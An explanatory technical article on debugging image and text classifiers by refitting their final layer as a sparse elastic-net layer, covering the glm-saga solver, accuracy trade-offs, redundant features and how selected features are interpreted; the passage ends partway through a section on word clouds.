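# Debugging deep networks with sparse, interpretable output layers

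## The final layer of a network and why it is hard to inspect

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into a thousand kinds of object or online comments into toxic and harmless. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules it uses to decide. When it fails, its builders can see that the answer is wrong but not why. Sparse decision layers are one technique for finding the reason. The engineer refits only the network's last layer, so that each class depends on a few dozen internal measurements instead of thousands, few enough for a person to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) described this technique in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* and tested it on image and text classifiers.

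### Features and a weighted sum

The technique rests on a way of cutting the network in two. Every layer except the last belongs to the feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers. Each number is a deep feature: the activation of one unit in the layer just before the end, high when the input contains whatever pattern that unit responds to. The last layer is the decision layer, and it does nothing but arithmetic. For each class it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. With *m* features, the score of class *k* is

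$$s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, f_j + b_k$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature *j*, $W_{kj}$ is its weight for class *k*, and $b_k$ is the bias. The product $W_{kj} f_j$ is the feature's contribution to that class. The class with the highest score wins. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

Suppose a network has two classes and three features, which respond to orange colour, fins and water. Someone gives it a photograph of a goldfish in a tank.

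| | Activation | Weight for "goldfish" | Contribution | Weight for "lemon" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange colour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.4 | 2.80 |
| Fins | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Water | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 | −0.4 | −0.60 |
| Bias | | | −0.20 | | 0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **4.35** | | **2.15** |

"Goldfish" scores 2.2 higher than "lemon", which the softmax turns into a probability of about 90%. The colour favours "lemon" by 0.8. The fins favour "goldfish" by 1.0 and the water by 2.4, which is more than the total margin. If the water feature is set to zero, "lemon" wins, 2.75 to 2.55. The table therefore gives reason to suspect that this network recognizes goldfish largely by their tanks. Readers can see this without any approximation or theory, because the table shows the complete calculation from features to scores.

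### Two million weights

Real decision layers are too big for such a table. The standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses the network, tabulates its last steps. The extractor outputs 2,048 grids of seven by seven activations. The network averages each grid into one number, so a deep feature measures how strongly a pattern is present but not where it is. The decision layer then turns the 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the dataset of everyday objects that engineers usually train it on.

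The decision layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so it has 2,048 × 1,000 = 2,048,000 weights, plus 1,000 biases. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, lists 25,557,032 parameters for the whole network, so this layer holds about 8% of them. It is the simplest part of the network, but a reader who spent one second on each weight would still need 569 hours, or about fourteen working weeks. Understanding the weights would take longer, because the reader can't interpret a weight of 0.03 on feature 1,187 without knowing what that feature responds to. In a dense decision layer, nearly every feature has a nonzero weight for every class, so judging a single class requires knowing what nearly all 2,048 features respond to.

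### What debugging means here

Wong and colleagues aim to debug networks, not to explain fully how they decide. They define debugging as helping model builders uncover unexpected behaviour, with as much of the search automated as possible. This goal is modest and practical, because a tool can meet it by finding one serious fault, even if most of the network remains obscure.

Much of this unexpected behaviour consists of spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a learned link between a class and something that often accompanies the class but is not part of it, like the water around the goldfish. In a skin-cancer study, *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) took close-up photographs of skin lesions and covered each lesion with a black box that hid about 70% of the image. They then trained and tested a network on what was left, mostly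 healthy skin and artefacts of the photography. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, where guessing gives 50%. The network reached 71.1% without seeing the lesions, against 86.3% on the untouched images. A benchmark based on the answers of 157 German dermatologists, who saw 100 whole images, is 67%. The comparison is loose because the test images were different, but a network that cannot see the lesion should score far below that benchmark.

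It is harder to tell what the network was using instead. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, marked by hand which of 2,594 images contained any of seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches stuck to the skin. Wong and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that skin-lesion detectors rely on visual artifacts, but each artifact on its own correlated only modestly with malignancy. The network may add up many weak cues or, as Bissoto and colleagues think more probable, exploit small differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. When the researchers replaced everything outside the lesion with an average background, the score on covered lesions fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, so the surroundings certainly mattered. But if the network relies on differences people cannot see, sparse decision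 layers will have trouble revealing them, because the method depends on a person looking at a pattern and naming it.

Deciding that a cue is spurious also takes knowledge from outside the network. For example, lesion size is a legitimate sign to dermatologists, and the surrounding skin may also be informative. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore leave the decision to domain experts. For everyday photographs, Wong and colleagues use a cruder test that anyone can apply, which is whether the pattern is part of the object or its surroundings.

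You can test a suspected correlation with a counterfactual input, which is an input changed slightly so that the model's prediction changes. If painting out the water but leaving the fish untouched changes the prediction from "goldfish" to "lemon", the model was relying on the water. (Covering the skin lesions was a different kind of experiment, because the researchers retrained the network on the covered images instead of testing an existing one.) Counterfactual inputs can also show someone who has received an unwelcome decision what would have changed it.

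### The trouble with explaining one thing at a time

By 2021 engineers had many tools for explaining networks, most of which explained either one prediction or one unit. A saliency map, for instance, is a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the network's answer for a single image. LIME finds influential words or image regions by fitting a simple local model. Feature visualization explains a single unit by synthesizing an image that activates it strongly. Wong and colleagues thought such local explanations were a poor guide to a model's overall behaviour, and they had evidence for this.

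Some saliency maps have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even as the network lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM did change, as they should, so the failure is limited to particular methods.

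A saliency map that accurately reflects the model may still not help the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which birds always appeared against sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time when no animals were shown. Saliency maps correctly highlighted the background. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, Integrated Gradients, both models got a 3. Some participants recommended the faulty model even though most had noticed that the maps highlighted the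 wrong part of the image.

A later study by Adebayo and colleagues is closer to real debugging, because its participants did not always know what to look for. The researchers imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis by a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, and who has no idea that the tag matters. They built models with similar planted faults and tested 200 people, warning only some of them about possible spurious signals. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned participants find the fault. Only one method helped those who were warned, and only when the signal was visible to them. The study came after the sparse-layer proposal but strengthens the case for it considerably, because an explanation that can only confirm a suspicion does not help an engineer find a fault they don't already suspect.

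Single units can also mislead because a unit with a clear meaning may have little effect on the network's output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text network whose activation tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. This can happen because many units can carry the same information.

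Later work has not dispelled these doubts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. The paper collects similar failures in AI, where saliency maps and several newer methods yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that these failures arise because the same observations often fit several incompatible explanations equally well.

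### Keeping the features and refitting the layer

The decision layer is attractive to inspect because its weights are the same for every input, so reading them tells a person something about all the network's predictions at once. The obstacle is the number of weights. Wong and colleagues keep the trained feature extractor unchanged and replace the dense decision layer with a new one, fitted on the same features with an elastic net penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. That leaves about 20,000 to 30,000 nonzero weights out of two million, and the list for any one class fits on a page.

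The few features on that list entirely determine the new network's score for the class, which is a stronger explanation than a saliency map can offer. But a fault found in the sparse layer is a fact about the refitted model and only a clue about the original, so anyone who plans to deploy the original has to check for the fault there separately. The feature extractor, with its 23.5 million parameters, also remains opaque. To learn what a selected feature responds to, Wong and colleagues use feature visualization and LIME, the kind of tool they distrust, but the sparse layer narrows down which features they need to examine. In a dense layer, a feature with a striking meaning may be one of hundreds doing the same job, whereas each feature is far more likely to matter when a class has only 25.

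### The models and data of 2021

The same few models and datasets recur throughout this line of work. For images, Wong and colleagues used ResNet-50, trained either on ImageNet, a set of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, or on Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene such as "laundromat", "ski slope" and "volcano". For text, they used BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a passage into a list of features. One BERT model classifies sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Two others, Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT, classify Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Debiased-BERT was trained to rely less on mentions of identity groups. Most comments in the original test data are harmless, so a model could score above 90% by labeling every comment harmless. The researchers therefore balanced the test set so that guessing scores 50%.

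| Data | Model | Classes | Accuracy with the dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, standard | 1,000 | 74.03% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, robust | 1,000 | 61.23% |
| Places-10 | ResNet-50, standard | 10 | 83.30% |
| Places-10 | ResNet-50, robust | 10 | 80.20% |
| SST | BERT | 2 | 91.51% |
| Wikipedia comments, "toxic" label | Toxic-BERT | 2 | 83.33% |
| Wikipedia comments, "toxic" label | Debiased-BERT | 2 | 91.61% |

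A standard model learns from ordinary images, while a robust model learns from images that an adversary has altered during training by changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Wong and colleagues let the adversary take three steps and capped the total change at 3, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Robust training lowers accuracy on ImageNet by almost 13 percentage points, but it tends to produce features that people can understand when they visualize them. This is possibly because standard networks rely on faint patterns that people do not perceive and the adversary can easily destroy. The search for spurious correlations in ImageNet used a standard network. The tests of whether people could predict the model's answers, or see what had caused its mistakes, used a robust one, so their results may not apply to most networks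 in use, whose features are harder to interpret.

The models and tools used here date from 2021 or earlier, and ResNet-50 and BERT are much smaller than the models of 2026. But the method requires only that a network end in a linear layer.

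## Fitting a sparse final layer

The quickest way to make a decision layer sparse is magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and which engineers often use to compress networks. Wong and colleagues decided against it because statisticians already have methods for fitting sparse linear models with guarantees of optimality. Pruning can delete features that have small individual weights but matter together. Suppose that ten nearly identical features respond to water, that a dense layer gives each of them a weight of 0.24 for "goldfish", and that a single fin feature has a weight of 1.5. The water features together count for more than the fin feature, but pruning deletes them first. It also leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so they don't compensate for the loss. In the dense ImageNet layer, keeping only the ten largest weights per class cuts accuracy from 74.03% to 58.46%.

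Refitting the layer jointly determines which weights should be zero and what the others should be. The engineer computes the features, fits a series of layers ranging from empty to nearly dense, and picks one.

### Preparing the features

The feature extractor does not change, so each training example needs to pass through it only once. For ImageNet, the result is a table with about 1.28 million rows, one per image, and 2,048 columns, one per feature. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training examples as a validation set for choosing among the fitted layers.

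The engineer then standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The PyPI documentation for *glm saga*, the solver that Wong and colleagues released, lists this step as a requirement. Standardization is needed because the fitting procedure penalizes large weights. A feature whose activations are a hundred times smaller than another's needs a weight a hundred times larger to make the same contribution, so without standardization it would incur a much larger penalty because of its scale.

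Standardizing also changes how to interpret the layer. A value of zero now means the feature is at its average, so a feature with a positive weight raises the score when it is above its average and lowers the score when it is below. Dividing each weight by its feature's standard deviation and adjusting the bias to match gives an equivalent layer for the raw features.

### The penalty

Trying every possible set of features is out of the question. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 25 features out of 2,048, and that is for one class. The elastic net replaces this search with a penalty on the size of the weights. Let $x_i$ be the standardized features of example *i*, $y_i$ its correct class and *N* the number of examples. The solver looks for the weights *W* and biases *b* that minimize

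$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(Wx_i + b,\; y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k,j}\left[\alpha\,|W_{kj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,W_{kj}^2\right]$$

The first part is the loss, which measures how badly the layer fits the data. For classification, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the correct class. The second part is the penalty. λ sets its overall strength, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture of absolute values (L1) and squares (L2). The method is the lasso when α = 1, which leaves only the L1 term, and ridge regression when α = 0, which leaves only the L2 term. The PyPI page lists 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values of α, so in practice the penalty is mostly L1. The penalty does not apply to the biases.

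Only the L1 part of the penalty produces exact zeros. As a weight moves away from zero, the L1 penalty grows at the rate λα, so the move lowers the sum of loss and penalty only if the loss falls faster than that. Otherwise, the best value for the weight is exactly zero. The L2 penalty has zero slope at zero, and almost any feature reduces the loss a little, so under L2 alone nearly every weight ends up small but nonzero.

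### How the solver sets a weight to zero

The solver applies this rule in small steps. It first moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by the slope of the loss times a step size γ. It then applies the penalty through what mathematicians call a proximal step. If *v* is the value of a weight after the first move, and we write $\lambda_1 = \gamma\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2 = \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$, the new weight is

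$$\mathrm{prox}(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{v - \lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } v > \lambda_1 \\[2mm] \dfrac{v + \lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } v < -\lambda_1 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If λ is 0.1, and γ = 0.1 and α = 0.99 as in Wong and colleagues' timing tests, then $\lambda_1$ is 0.0099 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.0001. A weight of 0.0500 shrinks to (0.0500 − 0.0099) / 1.0001, or about 0.0401. A weight of 0.0060 becomes exactly zero because it lies between −0.0099 and 0.0099. It can leave zero later only if a single gradient step on the loss moves it more than 0.0099 from zero, which requires a slope steeper than 0.099, the same threshold λα as before.

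The version in Wong and colleagues' appendix has a sign error. Its second case applies when *v* is below $\lambda_1$, but the condition should be *v* below $-\lambda_1$. As printed, the formula would give almost no zeros. The software seems to be unaffected, since PyPI lists tests that compare its output with that of solvers in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and find that they match.

### The regularization path

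Nobody knows in advance which λ will give 25 features per class, so the solver tries a hundred of them. The series of layers that results is the regularization path. It begins at lambda-max, the smallest penalty at which every weight is still zero. This value does not require a search. Under squared-error loss, which Wong and colleagues use to explain the method, it is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\max_j |r_j|}{\alpha}$$

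Here $r_j$ is the correlation, across the training examples, between feature *j* and the target, which is also standardized. The most strongly correlated feature sets the starting point. In classification, the solver begins with a layer that has only biases, which predicts each class at its overall frequency, and uses the steepest slope of the loss there to set the starting point.

The penalty decreases from lambda-max to 0.001 times lambda-max over 100 logarithmically spaced values, each about 7% smaller than the last. The solver starts each fit from the previous solution (a "warm start"), which saves a lot of computation because neighbouring solutions are usually close together.

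Suppose the goldfish network's three features are uncorrelated with one another, and their correlations with "goldfish" are 0.6 for water, 0.3 for fins and 0.1 for orange colour. With squared-error loss and a pure L1 penalty, each weight is its feature's correlation with "goldfish" minus λ, or zero if λ is larger.

| λ | Water | Fins | Orange colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (lambda-max) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
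| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The features enter one at a time, the most useful first. Wong and colleagues suggest that this order may also indicate how much each feature matters in the original network. In the classes they plotted, features that entered early seemed to fit the meaning of the class better than later ones. The order is less reliable when features overlap (see the end of this section).

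### Solving it for a million images

Statisticians had been fitting such paths for years with glmnet, a package that updates one weight at a time. It works well for small problems but is hard to run in parallel, so it cannot make good use of a GPU. Wong and colleagues wrote glm-saga, which keeps glmnet's path procedure but replaces its inner solver with SAGA, a method that works on small batches of examples.

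Batches are cheap but noisy. The slope of the loss over 512 images differs from the slope over the whole dataset, and this noise keeps nudging weights across the zero threshold. Ordinary neural-network training deals with this by shrinking the step size towards zero, which is slow. SAGA removes the noise with a memory. For every example it keeps the gradient (the list of slopes for all weights) from the last time that example came up. When a new batch arrives, the solver computes

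$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{prox}\big(W - \gamma\,(g - g' + \bar g)\big)$$

where *g* is the batch's average gradient now, *g′* is the average of the stored gradients for the same examples, and $\bar g$ is the average of the stored gradients for the whole dataset. It then stores the new gradients in place of the old. As the weights settle, *g* and *g′* become nearly equal, so the peculiarities of the batch cancel and what remains is close to the gradient over all the data. The method can therefore converge at a fixed step size.

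Storing a full gradient for each ImageNet example would take about 10 terabytes, too much to fit on a GPU, because each of the 1.28 million images has 2,048 slopes for each of 1,000 classes. But in a linear layer, the slopes for one example and one class are the example's features multiplied by the prediction error, which is the predicted probability, minus one if the class is the correct one. The solver already has the features, so it needs to store only the error, one number per example and class. This takes about 5 gigabytes, which does fit on a GPU.

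The solver cannot rebuild the gradient of the L2 penalty from the stored errors, because that gradient depends on the current weights and not on any example's features. Wong and colleagues therefore moved the L2 term into the proximal step, which is why the formula above divides by $1+\lambda_2$. The loss that remains outside that step may be nearly flat in some directions. The known convergence analysis for SAGA with batches requires this loss to curve upwards everywhere by some minimum amount, so the convergence guarantee no longer strictly applies. The complete objective still has a single best set of weights whenever α is below 1, and Wong and colleagues found that the solver reached good solutions quickly in practice.

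The solver also needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops too early, features whose weights would have reached zero are still counted. The simpler of its two rules ends the fit when the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights and biases is at most 0.0001. Wong and colleagues found this enough for most problems. On ImageNet, where progress varies more from batch to batch, they stopped once the training loss had failed to improve by more than 0.0001 for over five passes through the data. This second rule is described on the solver's PyPI page as more accurate but usually slower.

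### Running times

To time the solver, Wong and colleagues used the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to fit a new decision layer for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Both programs computed a full path of 100 penalties.

| Training examples | glmnet (minutes) | glm-saga (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
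| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

At full size, glmnet took 13 hours and glm-saga took about half an hour. But glmnet ran on a six-core Intel processor and glm-saga on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so the ratio of 24 to 1 does not measure how much better the algorithm is. The growth in each solver's running time is more informative. Increasing the data tenfold, from 5,000 examples to 50,000, multiplied glmnet's time by 13 and glm-saga's by 1.5. The increase for glm-saga was small partly because the smaller problems left the graphics card 80 to 90% idle. The full ImageNet path took about six hours on one GPU. Wong and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which ordinary neural-network training took about four hours to fit the CIFAR-10 layer for one penalty value.

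Later work made the same solver faster. *Datamodels* (2022), a study that predicts a network's outputs from the list of images it trained on, required up to 60,000 sparse regressions on a table of 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns. Standard packages ran out of memory or did not finish in reasonable time. Wong and colleagues' solver, glm-saga, finished but needed several GPU-hours per regression. *Datamodels* sped it up with a faster data loader, custom GPU code that used less memory, and a change that allowed thousands of regressions to be fitted in one pass. A decision layer would benefit from the first two changes but gain little from the third, because glm-saga already fits all the classes together.

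Other solvers have appeared, but their tests are less informative about decision layers. *Beyond L1* (2022) introduced skglm, which fitted elastic nets orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn. *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net* (Yang and Hastie, 2024) presented adelie. When the penalty keeps or drops weights in groups, adelie fits whole paths 3 to 10 times faster than the next fastest package, but on the plain lasso it only matches glmnet. Grouping is relevant here because glm-saga can treat all of a feature's weights as one group, so that each feature is either available to every class or removed from the layer.

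GPU solvers do not always perform best. *Benchopt* (2022) compared 17 lasso solvers on four datasets and found that those running on GPUs did well in most settings, but without a clear advantage. *GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra* (2026) presented a new GPU method that solved two large elastic-net problems, in about 52 and 14 minutes, that no competing solver could solve. Those problems were dense, as tables of deep features usually are. But the method restricted every weight to between 0 and 1, whereas a decision layer also needs negative weights. On a third dense problem, an older GPU solver was 12 times faster than the new method.

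Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, are the strongest critics of the newer methods. They ran solvers on an ordinary desktop processor, mostly on data with a million or more features, and SAGA often failed to finish within 24 hours. On one dataset where SAGA exceeded that limit, Liblinear, a much older program, took 24 seconds. However, they tested scikit-learn's version of SAGA, not glm-saga, and their datasets have hundreds of times more columns than a layer of deep features, with most of those columns nearly always zero. Their result is therefore a reason not to use SAGA for everything, but it does not invalidate the timings above.

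Raff and Holt also criticize the common practice of testing penalties only down to a thousandth of lambda-max. On their data, this range covered only extreme penalties, which kept about a hundred features or fewer out of millions, and the most accurate models needed much weaker ones. glm-saga uses the same range. A sparse decision layer needs strong penalties, but if the path ends before accuracy levels off, its best layer is a poor reference for judging the others. According to PyPI, a default setting guards against this by fitting one more layer with no penalty.

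### Choosing one layer, and what it costs

Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best layer's. They present the threshold as an illustration and expect users to set their own. The table compares their chosen layers with the original dense ones on test data.

| Model | Dense | Sparse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 74.03% | 72.24% | −1.79 |
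| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 61.23% | 59.99% | −1.24 |
| Places-10, standard ResNet-50 | 83.30% | 77.40% | −5.90 |
| Places-10, robust ResNet-50 | 80.20% | 77.80% | −2.40 |
| SST, BERT | 91.51% | 90.37% | −1.14 |
| Toxic-BERT, "toxic" | 83.33% | 82.47% | −0.86 |
| Toxic-BERT, "insult" | 72.72% | 77.14% | +4.42 |
| Debiased-BERT, "toxic" | 91.61% | 87.59% | −4.02 |
| Debiased-BERT, "threat" | 77.49% | 68.96% | −8.53 |

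(A second table in the same paper gives 90.71% for the sparse SST layer.)

On ImageNet the drop in accuracy is small, considering that the layer loses about 99% of its weights. Elsewhere it can be substantial. The 5% rule does not limit the drop on new data, because it compares each layer with the best refitted layer on the validation set. The results for Places-10 and the "threat" label show this.

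Wong and colleagues write that sparse toxic-comment classifiers generalize better than dense ones. They tested two BERT models on six labels each. In their figures for the chosen layers, the sparse layer did better only on insults in one model, and worse in the other eleven cases. Debiased-BERT lost 5.7 points on average. The gain on insults may not come from sparsity, since the sparse layer was also refitted separately from the original training. Comparing it with a dense layer refitted in the same way would separate the two effects.

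Wong and colleagues also used different layers in different experiments. To test whether people could predict the robust ImageNet model's answers, they used a layer with 57.65% accuracy and an average of 39 features per class instead of the one in the table.

Much sparser layers lose far more accuracy. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) ran glm-saga on a ResNet-50 with an average of at most five features per class. ImageNet accuracy dropped to 58.0%, from 76.1% with their dense layer. They then retrained the features to suit the sparse layer, which recovered most of the loss. With fixed features, 20 to 30 per class is a compromise between readability and accuracy.

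The elastic net is guaranteed to optimize its penalized objective, but not to find the most accurate layer for a given number of features, and its L1 penalty shrinks the weights it keeps. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) address the harder problem of finding the best model with at most *k* features. Their method repeatedly splits the possible models into groups and discards any group that provably cannot beat the best model found so far. Processing many groups at once on a GPU made it up to one or two orders of magnitude faster than processing them one by one. They note that the lasso can give poor solutions when features are highly correlated, as deep features often are.

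### Near-duplicate features

Suppose two features respond to water in almost the same way. The layer needs a total weight of about 1 on water, and it could put all of it on one feature or half on each. The L1 penalty is the same either way, since 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. The L2 penalty is lower when the weight is shared, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². Wong and colleagues list this grouping effect, in which highly correlated features become nonzero together, among the advantages of the elastic net. At α = 0.99, however, sharing the weight lowers the total penalty by only about a quarter of one percent, so a slight difference in how well the two features predict the class can easily outweigh it.

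A case small enough to solve by hand shows how strongly the weights depend on α. The two water features have a correlation of 0.95. Their correlations with "goldfish" are 0.60 and 0.57, so either alone would predict it about equally well. With squared-error loss and λ = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| α | First water feature | Second water feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
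| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |

At 0.99 the second feature disappears, although it predicts almost as well as the first. A person reading the sparse layer would not learn that this feature is related to goldfish, even though the original dense layer may rely on it heavily. So a feature's absence from a sparse layer does not show that the original network ignores it.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso. In their setup, an important quantity is hidden, but the lasso has two equally good, nearly identical measurements of it and a third feature that matters less. As the sample grows and the two measurements become more alike, the lasso is equally likely to pick either measurement first, then picks the weaker third feature, and adds the other measurement only much later. Order of entry is therefore an unreliable measure of importance, since a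 feature may enter late only because a nearly identical one entered first.

Near-duplicate features also undermine the usual stability check, which refits the model on many random halves of the data and counts how often each feature appears. Each fit tends to select only one of the near-duplicates, so the count is divided between them. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) restates the consequence of the proof, which is that each of the two important features appears in about half of the fits, while the less important one appears in nearly all of them. Keeping only features with a high count could therefore discard the strongest signal in the data.

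Deep features are often redundant. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on a random 20% of the features in ResNet-50's last layer. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on all of them. Harder tasks required more of the features. For a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, they could discard only about 20% before accuracy fell below 90% of the full layer's. The redundancy was greater in a robust ResNet-50, the kind of network that Wong and colleagues used when they tested people's understanding. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in wide networks, where a large enough random sample of the final features behaves like a complete, narrower network. Neither study examined which features glm-saga picks, but both suggest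 that many different selections would work about equally well.

Rerunning the solver with a new random seed should make almost no difference to which features are selected, because the objective has a single solution when α is below 1. A different sample of training images could change which of several near-duplicate features is selected. This may happen less often with a million images and fixed features than in the small samples that statisticians worry about, since even a slight advantage for one feature would show up consistently. Retraining the network from a new seed is a bigger change, because feature 1,187 in one network has no particular relation to feature 1,187 in another.

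Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for breaking a network's activations into interpretable features, are partly comparable to sparse decision layers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different features, though the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. A decision layer's selection should be more stable, because the layer only picks from existing features, while an autoencoder learns new ones. Still, the study's warning applies to both methods, since a feature that makes sense to a person may not reappear in the next run.

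Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Faletto and Bien group correlated features and count how often any member of a group appears, so similar features no longer split the count between them. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) uses a similar idea without fixed groups, and treats a feature as stable if combinations of the selected features can nearly reproduce it. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) adjusts the penalty on each feature according to its predictive power after allowing for correlations, which makes the choice between near-duplicates less arbitrary. Liu and Lodi's solver can collect every model almost as good as the best one, which would show directly which features are interchangeable.

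Once the sparse layer has selected a water feature, a simpler precaution is to search the other 2,047 columns for features that correlate strongly with it and check their weights in the original dense layer. If someone removes only the selected feature and refits, the new sparse layer may just use one of the correlated features instead.

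## Working out what each selected feature responds to

Each feature in the sparse layer is labeled only with a number, so someone still has to work out which patterns activate it. Wong and colleagues did this with feature visualization and LIME, and for text they collected LIME's results into word clouds.

### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization keeps the network fixed and adjusts an image to raise a feature's activation. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the activation, changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. For the ImageNet class "quill", the images produced for the sparse layer's features seemed to show a feather-like texture and a glass bottle.

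On a standard network, this plain procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the feature but means nothing to a person. For standard networks, Wong and colleagues therefore used Lucid, a software library that restricts the search. In simplified form, it looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big( \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f_j(T(x))\big] - \mu\, R(x) \Big)$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature *j*. *T* is a small random transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, so the pattern has to work in slightly different positions. *R* penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and μ sets the strength of that penalty. The program also adjusts the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier components) instead of pixel by pixel, which further discourages fine-grained patterns. These restrictions make the image easier to read, but the engineer chooses them, and different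 choices can give a different image for the same feature.

Even with these restrictions, visualizations of standard networks are often hard to interpret. On a robust network, plain gradient steps on the pixels are enough to produce recognizable patterns. So Wong and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 for the visualizations in their main figures and in the two studies that showed people visualizations, despite its lower accuracy (about 61% on ImageNet with a dense layer, against 74% for the standard network). The robust network's visualizations don't help an engineer who wants to deploy the standard network, because the two networks learned different features. When Wong and colleagues searched a standard network for spurious correlations, they showed people photographs that strongly activated each feature instead of synthesized images.

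### Finding the part of a photograph that matters

LIME normally explains a class score, but Wong and colleagues used it to find which parts of an image activate a single feature. They ran it on the test images that activated the feature most strongly. LIME divides each image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random combinations of patches, records the activation each time, and fits a linear regression that predicts the activation from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest coefficients show where the feature's pattern appears.

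A person still has to name the pattern each feature responds to. If LIME highlights a patch of aquarium, the feature might respond to water, the colour blue or reflections on glass, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which. The figures show only the image that most activates each feature. Wong and colleagues found that the patches highlighted in that image were representative of those in further images, but later research on lower activations gives reason to be cautious about relying on the most activating image.

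### Word clouds for text

For text, Wong and colleagues ran LIME on every sentence in the validation set, which gave each word in each sentence a weight for its effect on the feature. They then averaged each word's weights over all its appearances:

$$\hat\beta_w = \frac{1}{K_w}\sum_{(i,j)\,:\,w_{ij}=w} \beta_{ij}$$

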